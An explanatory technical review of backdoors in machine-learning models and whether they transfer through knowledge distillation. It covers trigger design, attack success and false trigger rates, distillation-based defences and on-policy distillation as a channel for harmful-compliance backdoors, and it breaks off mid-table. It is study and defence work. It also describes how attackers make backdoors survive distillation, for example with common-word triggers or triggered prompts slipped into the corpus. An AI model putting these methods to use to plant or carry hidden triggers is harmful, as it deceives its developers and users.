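# Survival and removal of backdoors when poisoned models are distilled

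## Backdoors, distillation and how transfer is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Knowledge distillation is a common technique in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. If the teacher comes from an untrusted source and contains a backdoor, the student may or may not acquire it along with the teacher's useful abilities. Attackers look for backdoors that survive distillation, while defenders have tried to use distillation to remove them.

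### What a backdoor is

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A classifier reads US street signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a special sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger and the speed-limit label is the target behaviour. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple example for language models, in which the model answers ordinary instructions but replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." if the instruction contains the rare string "tq". Gu and colleagues define a trigger as "some secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input, so it need not be an object or a string. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer in French whenever the prompt contains a female name.

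An attacker has two things to achieve. The model must do well on the user's own test data, or else the user will reject it, and it must produce the target when the trigger is present. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write this as one training objective with two parts, which the attacker minimises on average over clean examples (x, y):

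L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), t)

Here f is the model, x a clean input, y its correct answer, δ the trigger and t the target. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The left-hand part trains the model to give correct answers on clean inputs, and the right-hand part trains it to give the target on triggered ones. A large network can usually satisfy both because they apply to different inputs.

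In practice the attacker often just mixes poisoned examples into the training data. Sumit and colleagues fine-tune their teachers on 2,000 instructions, of which 200 contain "tq" and have the refusal as their answer. The objective doesn't specify what the model should do with an input that merely resembles a triggered one, such as an instruction that ends in some other odd pair of letters.

### How distillation works

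A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong classes are informative too. For example, a model is far more likely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both mistakes are unlikely. Distillation therefore trains the student on all the teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels.

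Confident teachers pose a difficulty, since most of this information then sits in numbers very close to zero. The remedy is a temperature τ, which divides every logit z before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose a teacher outputs logits of 6 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield" on an image of a stop sign. At temperature τ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. At τ = 4, they are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the student can easily learn from the order of the two wrong answers. The student also trains at τ = 4, then runs at τ = 1 after training.

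The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c)/Q(c)]

summed over the classes c. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Take a student that gives 0.63 to "stop" but swaps the other two values. The correct label alone could not tell this student from a perfect imitator, since both give the right class the same probability. The KL divergence is 0.045 (in natural logarithms), so training still has something to correct.

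Some papers instead minimise the cross-entropy with the soft labels. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this is equivalent, because the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change. Where correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues also add an ordinary loss on them. They multiply the soft-label loss by τ² because its gradients shrink roughly as 1/τ², and the balance between the two losses would otherwise shift with the temperature.

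If the teacher has the sticker backdoor, its probabilities on a stop sign with the sticker might be 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 at τ = 1, while a student without the backdoor gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The KL divergence is about 4.4, which would push the student very strongly towards the target. But the loss averages only over the transfer corpus, the inputs on which the developer queries the teacher and trains the student. If no image in the corpus has the sticker, the loss doesn't include this term.

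### What the student sees

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Distillation methods differ in how much of this probability information the student receives.

In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text generated by the teacher, so it gets one token per position and no information about the alternatives. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method for machine translation. It used the teacher to search for a high-probability translation of each training sentence, then trained the student on these translations as ordinary training data. With today's chat models, developers commonly sample the teacher's responses instead.

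Logit distillation adds those alternatives. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt helpfully but gives 3% probability to a first word that would begin a refusal. The sampled answer will usually contain no trace of that 3%, but the probabilities include it. Few experiments need the entire vocabulary. Dubiński and colleagues keep the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) keeps 1,000. The responses on which the student matches these probabilities often come from the teacher too, so the student frequently receives both the teacher's text and its probabilities.

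Feature distillation trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, order the methods by the access they require to the teacher. Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text (black-box access), logit distillation needs its output scores (grey-box), and feature distillation needs the model itself (white-box).

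In on-policy distillation, the student trains on responses it writes itself, because in use it must continue from its own text, mistakes included, and training only on text from other sources does not prepare it for that. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compares the student's token probabilities with the teacher's at each position of the student's response. The comparison can use forward KL, KL(P‖Q), or reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), where P is the teacher's distribution and Q is the student's. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL gives most weight to tokens that are likely under the student and penalises those that the teacher would rarely produce.

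The most common implementation needs even less computation. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), it evaluates only the token that the student wrote, so the student receives one comparison per position. A poor score makes that token less likely but, as Song and Zheng point out, does not identify a better one.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) covers a different technique from model distillation. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a tiny synthetic one.

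### Three situations that share a vocabulary

Papers on backdoors and distillation describe at least three different arrangements of teacher, student and poisoning, and a finding from one may not hold in another.

The arrangement that most people have in mind is an untrusted teacher with a fresh student. A developer obtains a model from a public repository and distils it into a separate student that has no backdoor at the start. Any backdoor in the student must then arrive through the distillation. Authors differ on how much else the attacker can do:

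- Hong and colleagues let the attacker release the poisoned model and nothing more. Their developer lacks the teacher's training data and has to distil on synthetic or unrelated inputs, which is known as data-free distillation.
- De Muri and colleagues grant the attacker some foresight. Developers tend to reuse well-known public datasets, so an attacker can guess the transfer corpus and choose a trigger to suit it.
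- Sumit and colleagues also let the attacker slip triggered prompts into the corpus, although the teacher still writes the responses.

In repair, the untrusted model is itself the student. Its owner suspects a backdoor but wants to keep the model, and so trains it to imitate a better-behaved teacher, for instance a copy that has had further training on clean data. Because the backdoor is already in the student's weights, training has to remove it, whereas a fresh student only has to avoid learning it. There is no obvious reason why a procedure that does one should also do the other. The boundary is not always sharp, since *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) aims to repair a suspicious model but uses that model as the teacher, distilling its predictions on clean images.

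Poisoned distillation inputs can also give a student a backdoor when the teacher is clean. If an attacker only pastes a patch onto pictures of deer and labels them "frog", the teacher still recognises deer, and its soft labels pull the student back towards the right answer. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, get around this by altering each deer picture, almost invisibly, until the clean teacher classifies it as a frog. They then add the patch and keep only the pictures that the teacher still classifies as frogs. The label and the soft labels now agree on "frog", and the patch is what the poisoned pictures have in common. Inspecting the teacher would not reveal a backdoor, because the teacher is clean.

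Suppose a student shows the target behaviour on 5% of triggered inputs. If the teacher was untrusted, this suggests that the backdoor mostly failed to transfer. If distillation was used as a repair, 5% is a good result only if the rate was much higher beforehand. If the distillation inputs were poisoned, the rate measures the effect of the attack on the corpus and gives no evidence about whether the teacher has a backdoor.

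### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which a model shows the target behaviour. For classifiers, the test should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, on a test with ten equally common classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% by classifying every input correctly. For text, evaluators must also decide what counts as the target behaviour. If it is a refusal, for example, a student may refuse in its own words, and a test for an exact match with the planted sentence would miss it.

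The false trigger rate (FTR), as De Muri and colleagues use the term, is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses it more narrowly, for how often fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor. For example, if the trigger is a long sentence about seeing a film with friends at a nearby cinema, a reviewer might innocently write half of it, which could set off the backdoor. Figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

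The ASR means little without the FTR. The following example uses invented numbers. Three students are distilled from a teacher that refuses when a prompt contains a trigger. Each student answers 200 harmless prompts twice, once with the trigger and once without.

| Student | Refusals with trigger | Refusals without trigger | ASR | FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
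| B | 190 | 184 | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| C | 24 | 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

A and B have the same ASR, but B refuses nearly everything, and its three-point gap is small enough to be chance with this many prompts. Something has gone wrong with B, but these figures are not good evidence of a backdoor. C is more likely to have inherited part of a backdoor, even though its ASR is far lower than B's. This problem arises in practice when the target behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. A student that loses some of its safety training during distillation will comply more often with or without the trigger, which raises its ASR even if it has not inherited a backdoor.

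Even with the FTR subtracted, the ASR may include errors that the trigger would cause in a model with no backdoor, for instance by garbling the sentence. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes measuring the difference in ASR between a poisoned model and a clean one. For distillation, the natural clean model is a student of the same kind that learned from a clean teacher on the same corpus. A student might also react to any unusual string, so Sumit and colleagues test control strings of the same length as the trigger and report the difference as selectivity.

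## Why distilling on clean inputs usually loses the backdoor

A developer who distils a backdoored teacher on inputs without the trigger usually gets a student without the backdoor, even if the student learns the teacher's ordinary behaviour well. Much of the explanation lies in the distillation loss. For a transfer corpus of n inputs x₁ to xₙ, a teacher T and a student S, the loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ KL(T(xᵢ)‖S(xᵢ))

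If the trigger never occurs in the corpus, no term in this average depends on the student's output for a triggered input. Two students that behave identically on the corpus therefore have the same loss, even if only one has the backdoor.

### A worked example

A toy classifier with two outputs, "stop" and "speed limit", shows how different two such students can be. Let v be 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, and let s be 1 if the sign has the attacker's sticker and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes a score

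z = wv + bs

and gives "stop" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weight w controls how it responds to the sign itself, and b controls how it responds to the sticker.

| Model | w | b | P("stop") on a clean stop sign | P("stop") on a stop sign with the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 3.89 | −7.78 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Student A | 3.89 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student B | 3.89 | −7.78 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

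Both students match the teacher exactly on clean signs, so both have zero loss. Student A correctly reads a stop sign with the sticker, while student B has the complete backdoor.

The gradient determines which student training produces. On a single sign, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is (Q − P)s, where P is the teacher's probability of "stop" and Q is the student's. Every clean sign has s = 0, so the derivative is zero and b keeps its initial value however long training lasts. A student that starts with b = 0 therefore ends up as student A.

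A real network has no single weight for the sticker. Training on clean images changes weights that also affect the output on triggered images, so the student's response to the sticker doesn't stay fixed as it does here, but nothing in particular pushes it towards the attacker's target. A student that has learned to recognise stop signs will probably recognise one with a small sticker, because most of the sign looks the same. This expectation about how networks generalise doesn't follow from the loss, so it needs experimental support.

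### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the backdoor does not affect the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. Suppose some stop signs in the corpus have a smudge that slightly resembles the sticker, so that s = 0.1. The teacher's probability of "stop" on these signs drops from 0.98 to about 0.96. It still classifies them correctly, and a developer would notice nothing odd. But student A gives them 0.98, so its loss is no longer zero, and it can match the teacher on both smudged and unmarked signs only by setting b to −7.78. With enough training, the student would acquire the entire backdoor without seeing the sticker. Training on the teacher's labels alone would not transfer the backdoor this way, because both kinds of sign have the label "stop".

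An attacker may also put a trace of the backdoor in the labels on purpose. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) present an attack that corrupts only the labels, and they list distillation among the situations in which a malicious third party might supply them. They observe that people used to consider a model safe from backdoors if it was trained only on clean images. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) also questions whether a clean corpus guarantees a clean student, even when the teacher has passed a backdoor check.

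The argument also assumes that the student starts without the backdoor. Hong and colleagues write this condition as S(x + δ) = S(x) for every input x, meaning that adding the trigger δ doesn't change the student's output. If the toy student starts as a copy of the teacher, b is already −7.78 and the loss is already zero, so distillation doesn't change the student.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* starts with a student copied from the backdoored teacher. Because the copy contains the backdoor, the method replaces a share of the weights in each layer with random values, generally a larger share in the deeper layers, before distilling on 5,000 clean images. In one test with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.0%, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

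The same experiments included ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the poisoned model on labelled clean images without randomising any weights. This reduced the BadNets ASR to 9.7%, so clean training can weaken a backdoor already in the weights, which is unexpected given the toy example. But fine-tuning failed almost completely against an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels, leaving the ASR at 97.1%, whereas randomising and distilling reduced it to 1.8%.

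### Ten poisoned image classifiers

Hong and colleagues ran the clearest test with fresh students, as a baseline for their work on data-free distillation. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor, by poisoning 10% of the training images. The triggers ranged from a small grid in the corner of the image to changes too faint to see. The team then distilled each teacher into a smaller network on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

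The teachers' ASRs ranged from 94.3% to 100%, while the students' ranged from 0% to 17.8%, with seven of the ten below 5%. Some triggered images would land in the target class by ordinary error, since these students misclassified roughly a quarter of clean images. A student that is wrong on 25% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, would put nearly 3% of images from other classes into the target class even without a trigger.

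Ordinary error of this kind doesn't explain the 17.8% from the 8-by-8-pixel square trigger. Part of the backdoor may have transferred. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the square may instead have covered features the student needed for classification, and a 3-by-3 version of the trigger gave just 1.7%. Hong and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy. Testing a clean teacher's student with the same square would have helped separate the two explanations.

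The students scored 13 to 22 points below their teachers on clean images, but two further results make it unlikely that they lost the backdoor because they learned too little overall. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (89.8% against 88.1%), yet the ASR fell from 98.8% to 0.3%. When Hong and colleagues used synthetic images to distill the CIFAR-10 teacher backdoored with the grid trigger, the student's ASR was 96.9%, although it was less accurate than the student distilled on clean photographs. A student of this size could evidently learn the backdoor, so the difference came from the inputs.

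### Six existing attacks on language models

De Muri and colleagues tested whether six existing language-model backdoors survive logit distillation. All six teachers were versions of Llama 2, and each backdoor was designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. Five teachers came from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of backdoored models. Other researchers had released the sixth after poisoning its training on human feedback. Every student started as a clean Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training. The transfer corpus was Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 general instructions.

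ASR and FTR were measured by giving each model 300 harmful requests with the trigger and the same requests without it. GPT-5-mini rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only those scoring above 4 counted as harmful.

| Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher FTR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
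| "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student had an attack success rate above 5.7%. Three of the six students complied no more often when the trigger was present than when it was absent. In the other three, the trigger raised compliance by at most three percentage points, or nine requests out of 300.

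Most of these teachers had weak backdoors. Four had an ASR below 25%, and the one that responds to any of three words complied only about five points more often with a trigger than without, which left its student very little to inherit. The "SUDO" model is better evidence, because ASR fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. The student apparently picked up the teacher's weaker general knowledge but not its backdoor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the unmodified Llama 2 model scored 0.46, while the "SUDO" teacher and its student both scored 0.38.

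De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to the rarity of the triggers. They found the trigger words in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. Attackers choose rare words because a common word would set off the backdoor in everyday use and might expose it. But a rare trigger also rarely if ever appears in the transfer corpus, so the student learns almost nothing about how the teacher responds to it. According to Sumit and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues likewise found that ordinary rare triggers don't transfer unless the student is exposed to them.

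The choice of target behaviour probably contributed too. A helpful answer to a harmless question looks much the same whether or not the model has a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. Even if an Alpaca instruction contained "SUDO", the student would learn little about the target behaviour from the teacher's response. The false trigger rates fit this explanation, because the "SUDO" teacher complied with 12.7% of harmful requests that had no trigger, while its student complied with only 1.3%. The student therefore failed to acquire the teacher's harmful compliance even where the trigger played no part.

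The rarity of the trigger still seems to matter. De Muri and colleagues also built a trigger from words common in Alpaca, and a Llama 2 student distilled on the same corpus then had an ASR of 25.3%. Their six-attack test therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that backdoors designed without distillation in mind tend not to survive it.

### Using the effect as a defence

Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, proposed distillation on clean inputs as a defence for image classifiers. They consider an attacker who adds marked images to a training set, and a user who unknowingly trains a model on it. The user also has some clean images but no labels for them, so can't train a new classifier on them directly. Distillation lets the user train a student on the backdoored model's outputs for those images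 instead. Because clean images don't activate the backdoor, the student learns the model's ordinary behaviour, and in their experiments it performed as well as a model that had never had a backdoor.

In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), they also use the student to find the poisoned images. The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Run the backdoored model on the clean, unlabelled images.
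2. Train a student to reproduce its outputs.
3. Run both models on the original training set.
4. Treat the images on which they disagree as possible poison.

If an attacker labels stop signs with a certain sticker as "speed limit" in the training data, the backdoored model learns to give that answer. The student distilled on clean inputs has never seen the sticker paired with "speed limit", so it will probably answer "stop" when shown a sign with the sticker. Both models should answer "stop" for a clean stop sign. A user can compare the two models' answers without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose.

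This works better the more closely the student matches the backdoored teacher on clean images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes and 500 of the images are poisoned. If the two models disagree on all the poisoned images and on 5% of the clean ones, the user gets 500 correct flags and 2,475 false ones. Sorting the flags by the teacher's answer would help, because the teacher puts all the poisoned images in the same target class, while the false flags should be spread over all ten. The target class would then have about 750 flags, two thirds of them correct, and each of the other classes would have about 250. Students as inaccurate as those of Hong and colleagues would produce far more false flags, because an accuracy gap of at least 13 points means that teacher and student disagree on at least 13% of clean test images.

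The user also needs to be sure that the distillation images are clean, so cannot take them unchecked from the suspect training set. If some of them contain the trigger, the backdoored model will give them the target label, and the student will learn to do the same. The two models would then agree on poisoned images, and comparing their outputs would not reveal those images.

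## How sampled text, token probabilities and on-policy training carry a backdoor

As with the smudged stop signs, a student that never sees the trigger can still learn from traces of the backdoor in the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs. In sampled text, these traces may be too faint to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher has a refusal backdoor and that 300 of 3,000 ordinary prompts contain a word resembling the trigger. The teacher begins a refusal with probability 1% on those 300 prompts and 0.5% on the rest. The sampled text would contain about three refusals for those 300 prompts, compared with one or two if the word made no difference, so chance could easily hide the pattern. Logit distillation gives the student the 1% probability directly for each of the 300 prompts.

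Experiments on much simpler networks are consistent with this. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students trained on a teacher's soft labels learned something about examples that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen.

### Refusal backdoors through text and through logits

Mansurov and colleagues compared text and logits directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B teachers on about 1,000 instructions, half of which contained a trigger and were answered with the same refusal sentence. They did this for each of four triggers: the made-up word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a combination of three common words ("name", "difference" and "many") chosen with a method adapted from De Muri and colleagues. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

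Each teacher had two students, one that started from the same model as the teacher and a smaller one from the same family (Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B). The transfer corpus was either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or 3,000 sequences of numbers, with no triggered prompts added to either. The students learned from the teacher's text alone or from its 1,000 highest logits at each position. GPT-4o-mini judged which responses were refusals.

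Sequence distillation did not transfer the backdoor. Over all triggers, students and both corpora, the sequence-distilled students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for the same models before distillation. Logit distillation raised the average to 9.9% with number sequences and 31.0% with Dolly. The Dolly results varied a great deal:

| Trigger | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B |
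|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 16.5% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 17.0% |
| 86465 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 44.0% | 27.0% |
| 19152 | 17.0% | 7.0% | 46.0% | 22.5% |
| "name", "difference", "many" | 69.0% | 19.0% | 85.5% | 56.5% |

Without the trigger, these students refused only 2.5% to 6% of the prompts, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer. The three-word trigger transferred best in every student, unsurprisingly, since its words are common in Dolly. The 41.5% for "BadMagic" is harder to explain, because when De Muri and colleagues distilled a teacher with the same trigger word, the student's ASR was 0.7%. Mansurov and colleagues describe that earlier work as sequence distillation, but it used logits too, so the kind of supervision can't account for the difference.

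The target behaviour is a more likely explanation, since a tendency to refuse can affect the teacher's probabilities on any Dolly question. The teachers seem to have had this tendency. On clean prompts, the Qwen teacher gave the tokens of the planted refusal sentence an average log-probability of −0.27, or about 76% per token. The original Qwen3-1.7B averaged −4.95, or 0.7% per token, even on triggered prompts. Much of a sentence is easy to predict once it has begun, but that is true for both models.

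The students refused mainly when the trigger was present, which a general inclination to refuse doesn't explain. They may have become quick to refuse any prompt that looked odd. Some refusals fit this idea. One student declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid in the query language, and another thought 19152 was a mistyped year. The original models answered these prompts, so the odd string alone was not enough to cause a refusal. But Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with clean ones, without control strings like those Sumit and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of the 41.5% is specific to "BadMagic".

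The two numeric triggers were chosen in the hope that they would transfer better through number sequences. This seemed to work in Gemma-4B, where refusal rates were 35.0% and 16.0% for the numeric triggers, 10.5% for "BadMagic" and 2.0% for the three-word trigger. In Qwen3-1.7B, one numeric trigger did better than both word triggers and the other did worse.

Most of these figures come from one training run each, so the differences between cells may be partly due to chance. Dubiński and colleagues trained three students by the same procedure with different random seeds, and the rate of target behaviour ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The contrast between text and logits is much more reliable, since it appears in both model families and with all four triggers.

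Text that never contains the trigger can still carry a backdoor if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues transferred their French-answering backdoor through number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name. A student trained only on sampled text needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate reached 17.0% during training but ended at 8.5%. The two experiments used different teachers, so the fifty-fold difference in data is only a rough guide to how much more information the probabilities contain.

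### Shared starting weights

Sharing the teacher's starting weights could also help a student learn to respond to a trigger it has never seen. Fine-tuning changes the original model's weights to produce the teacher. A student that starts from the same original can match the teacher's outputs by moving its own weights in a similar direction, and it may also pick up the part of the change that makes the teacher respond to the trigger.

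Mansurov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Dolly, logit-distilled students that began as the same model as their teacher averaged 28% (Qwen) and 54% (Gemma) over the four triggers, while the smaller students averaged 11% and 31%, though the smaller students differed in capacity as well as in starting weights. They still acquired some of the behaviour, so identical starting weights can't be essential.

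In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with the student's size fixed. They trained Qwen2.5 students on-policy with teachers that comply with harmful requests when the prompt ends in "SUDO". Each corpus had 1,000 clean prompts plus 10 to 100 triggered ones. The table gives the ASR after eight passes through the corpus (epochs), averaged over five sets of harmful requests.

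| Teacher and student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 98.4% |
| 7B to 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 83.7% |

With 30 triggered prompts, the 3B student had an ASR of 66.1% when its teacher was also a 3B model and 0.5% when its teacher was a 7B model. Both teachers had strong backdoors, so the relationship between teacher and student probably matters. Yet with 100 triggered prompts, the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher had the highest ASR of all. Sharing weights with the teacher apparently reduces the number of triggered prompts needed but doesn't determine how much of the backdoor can eventually transfer.

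This experiment always included some triggered prompts. Research on hidden traits covers training without direct exposure, but those traits are mostly unconditional. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one model. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to a student from another developer. A clean corpus is therefore probably less risky when a developer distils into an unrelated model, but these results don't justify the same confidence when the corpus contains triggered prompts.

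### Why exact matching gave zero

Mansurov and colleagues first scored their models with the attack success rate from *BackdoorLLM* (2024). They counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the planted refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored 0.0%, including the Gemma-4B student, which refused 85.5% of triggered prompts according to the judge.

The students refused, but not in the exact words of the planted sentence. Some gave a standard safety refusal, others responded as if they had not understood the question, and others began like the planted sentence and finished it differently. For Gemma-4B students distilled on Dolly logits, the average log-probability of the planted sentence's tokens on triggered prompts was −0.58, or about 56% per token. The sentence has roughly 20 tokens, so the probability of producing all of it is about e^(−0.58 × 20), or one in 100,000,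 even if the student is very likely to refuse.

The judge's much higher figures appear sound. On the teachers, which did repeat the planted sentence, the judge's figures were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. The judge also agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses. The figures are still open to some interpretation, because "I don't understand the question" is a reasonable reply to a prompt that three stray words have made ungrammatical.

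Exact matching therefore works for a teacher that learned the planted sentence directly but can miss the backdoor completely in a student. A 0% exact-match rate shows that the student doesn't recite the target, but it is weak evidence that the student lacks the behaviour. Tests of repair methods could have the same problem, since a partly repaired model may stop using the planted wording before it stops refusing. De Muri and colleagues used a judge, so exact matching doesn't explain their low student rates.

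Keyword rules can instead overstate a backdoor's success when the target behaviour is harmful compliance. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the response to a harmful request contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense or an unusually worded refusal counts as a success. A student damaged by distillation could therefore appear to have inherited a backdoor.

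### On-policy distillation

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that a backdoor gets through more easily in on-policy distillation, even though the student never trains on text written by the teacher. Their attacker releases a backdoored teacher and arranges for a small share of the student's training prompts to contain the trigger, an uncommon word in an irrelevant background sentence. In one pair of prompts, the triggered version mentions an article about an orchid and the clean version mentions an article about a flower.

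In each round of training, the student answers a batch of prompts, and the loss is the reverse KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. The attacker never supplies a harmful response. Fu and colleagues tested four pairs of Llama and Qwen models, with students from 1B to 8B parameters. All the teachers had an ASR of at least 85% and an FTR of at most 10%. When 0.5% of about 10,000 prompts contained triggers, the students' ASRs ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. When 2% did, several exceeded 60% and the highest was 89.2%.

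That highest figure comes from a Llama-3.2-3B student whose teacher began as the same model. For this pair, the team also ran three other methods with the same number of prompts and training steps:

| Method | Who writes the responses | ASR | FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse KL | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
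| Logit distillation, forward KL | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Logit distillation, reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

There is considerable uncertainty, with a reported spread of about 12 points either way for the on-policy difference and about 13 for sequence distillation. Still, on-policy training produced twice the difference that the same reverse KL loss produced on the teacher's responses, so the source of the text seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

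A likely reason is that the two reverse KL methods train the student on different text after the first token. At the first token the response is still empty, so both methods make the same comparison. After that, a student trained on the teacher's responses mostly practises continuing harmful answers that have already begun. A student trained on-policy writes mostly refusals at first, and the teacher's probabilities also push it to abandon a refusal partway through.

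Behaviours other than harmful compliance also transferred. At 2% exposure, students called positive text negative on more than 90% of triggered inputs and answered like a pirate on 69% to 77%.

### How the trigger enters the gradient

The effect of the trigger on training can be calculated for a single position in a response. Let P₁ be the teacher's probabilities when the prompt contains the trigger and P₀ its probabilities for the otherwise identical clean prompt, both after the same partial response. Let Q be the student's probabilities. For each possible next token v, define the log-ratio

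r(v) = log [P₁(v)/P₀(v)]

It is positive if the trigger makes the teacher favour the token more. The reverse KL losses with and without the trigger are L₁ = KL(Q‖P₁) and L₀ = KL(Q‖P₀). To isolate the trigger's effect, Fu and colleagues hold Q fixed and subtract one from the other:

L₁ − L₀ = Σ Q(v) log [Q(v)/P₁(v)] − Σ Q(v) log [Q(v)/P₀(v)] = −Σ Q(v) r(v)

The student's own log-probabilities cancel. What remains is the average log-ratio under the student's distribution, with a minus sign.

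Training changes Q through the student's logits z. Raising the logit of token v raises Q(v) at the rate Q(v)(1 − Q(v)) and lowers the probability of every other token u at the rate Q(u)Q(v). Applying this to the difference in losses gives

∂(L₁ − L₀)/∂z(v) = −Q(v) [r(v) − r̄], where r̄ = Σ Q(u) r(u)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so compared with the clean prompt, the triggered prompt raises the logit of any token whose log-ratio is above the student's average r̄.

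Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry", which begins a refusal, and "Sure", which begins a harmful answer. The student initially matches the teacher's clean behaviour.

| Token | Teacher, clean (P₀) | Teacher, triggered (P₁) | Student (Q) | Log-ratio r | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
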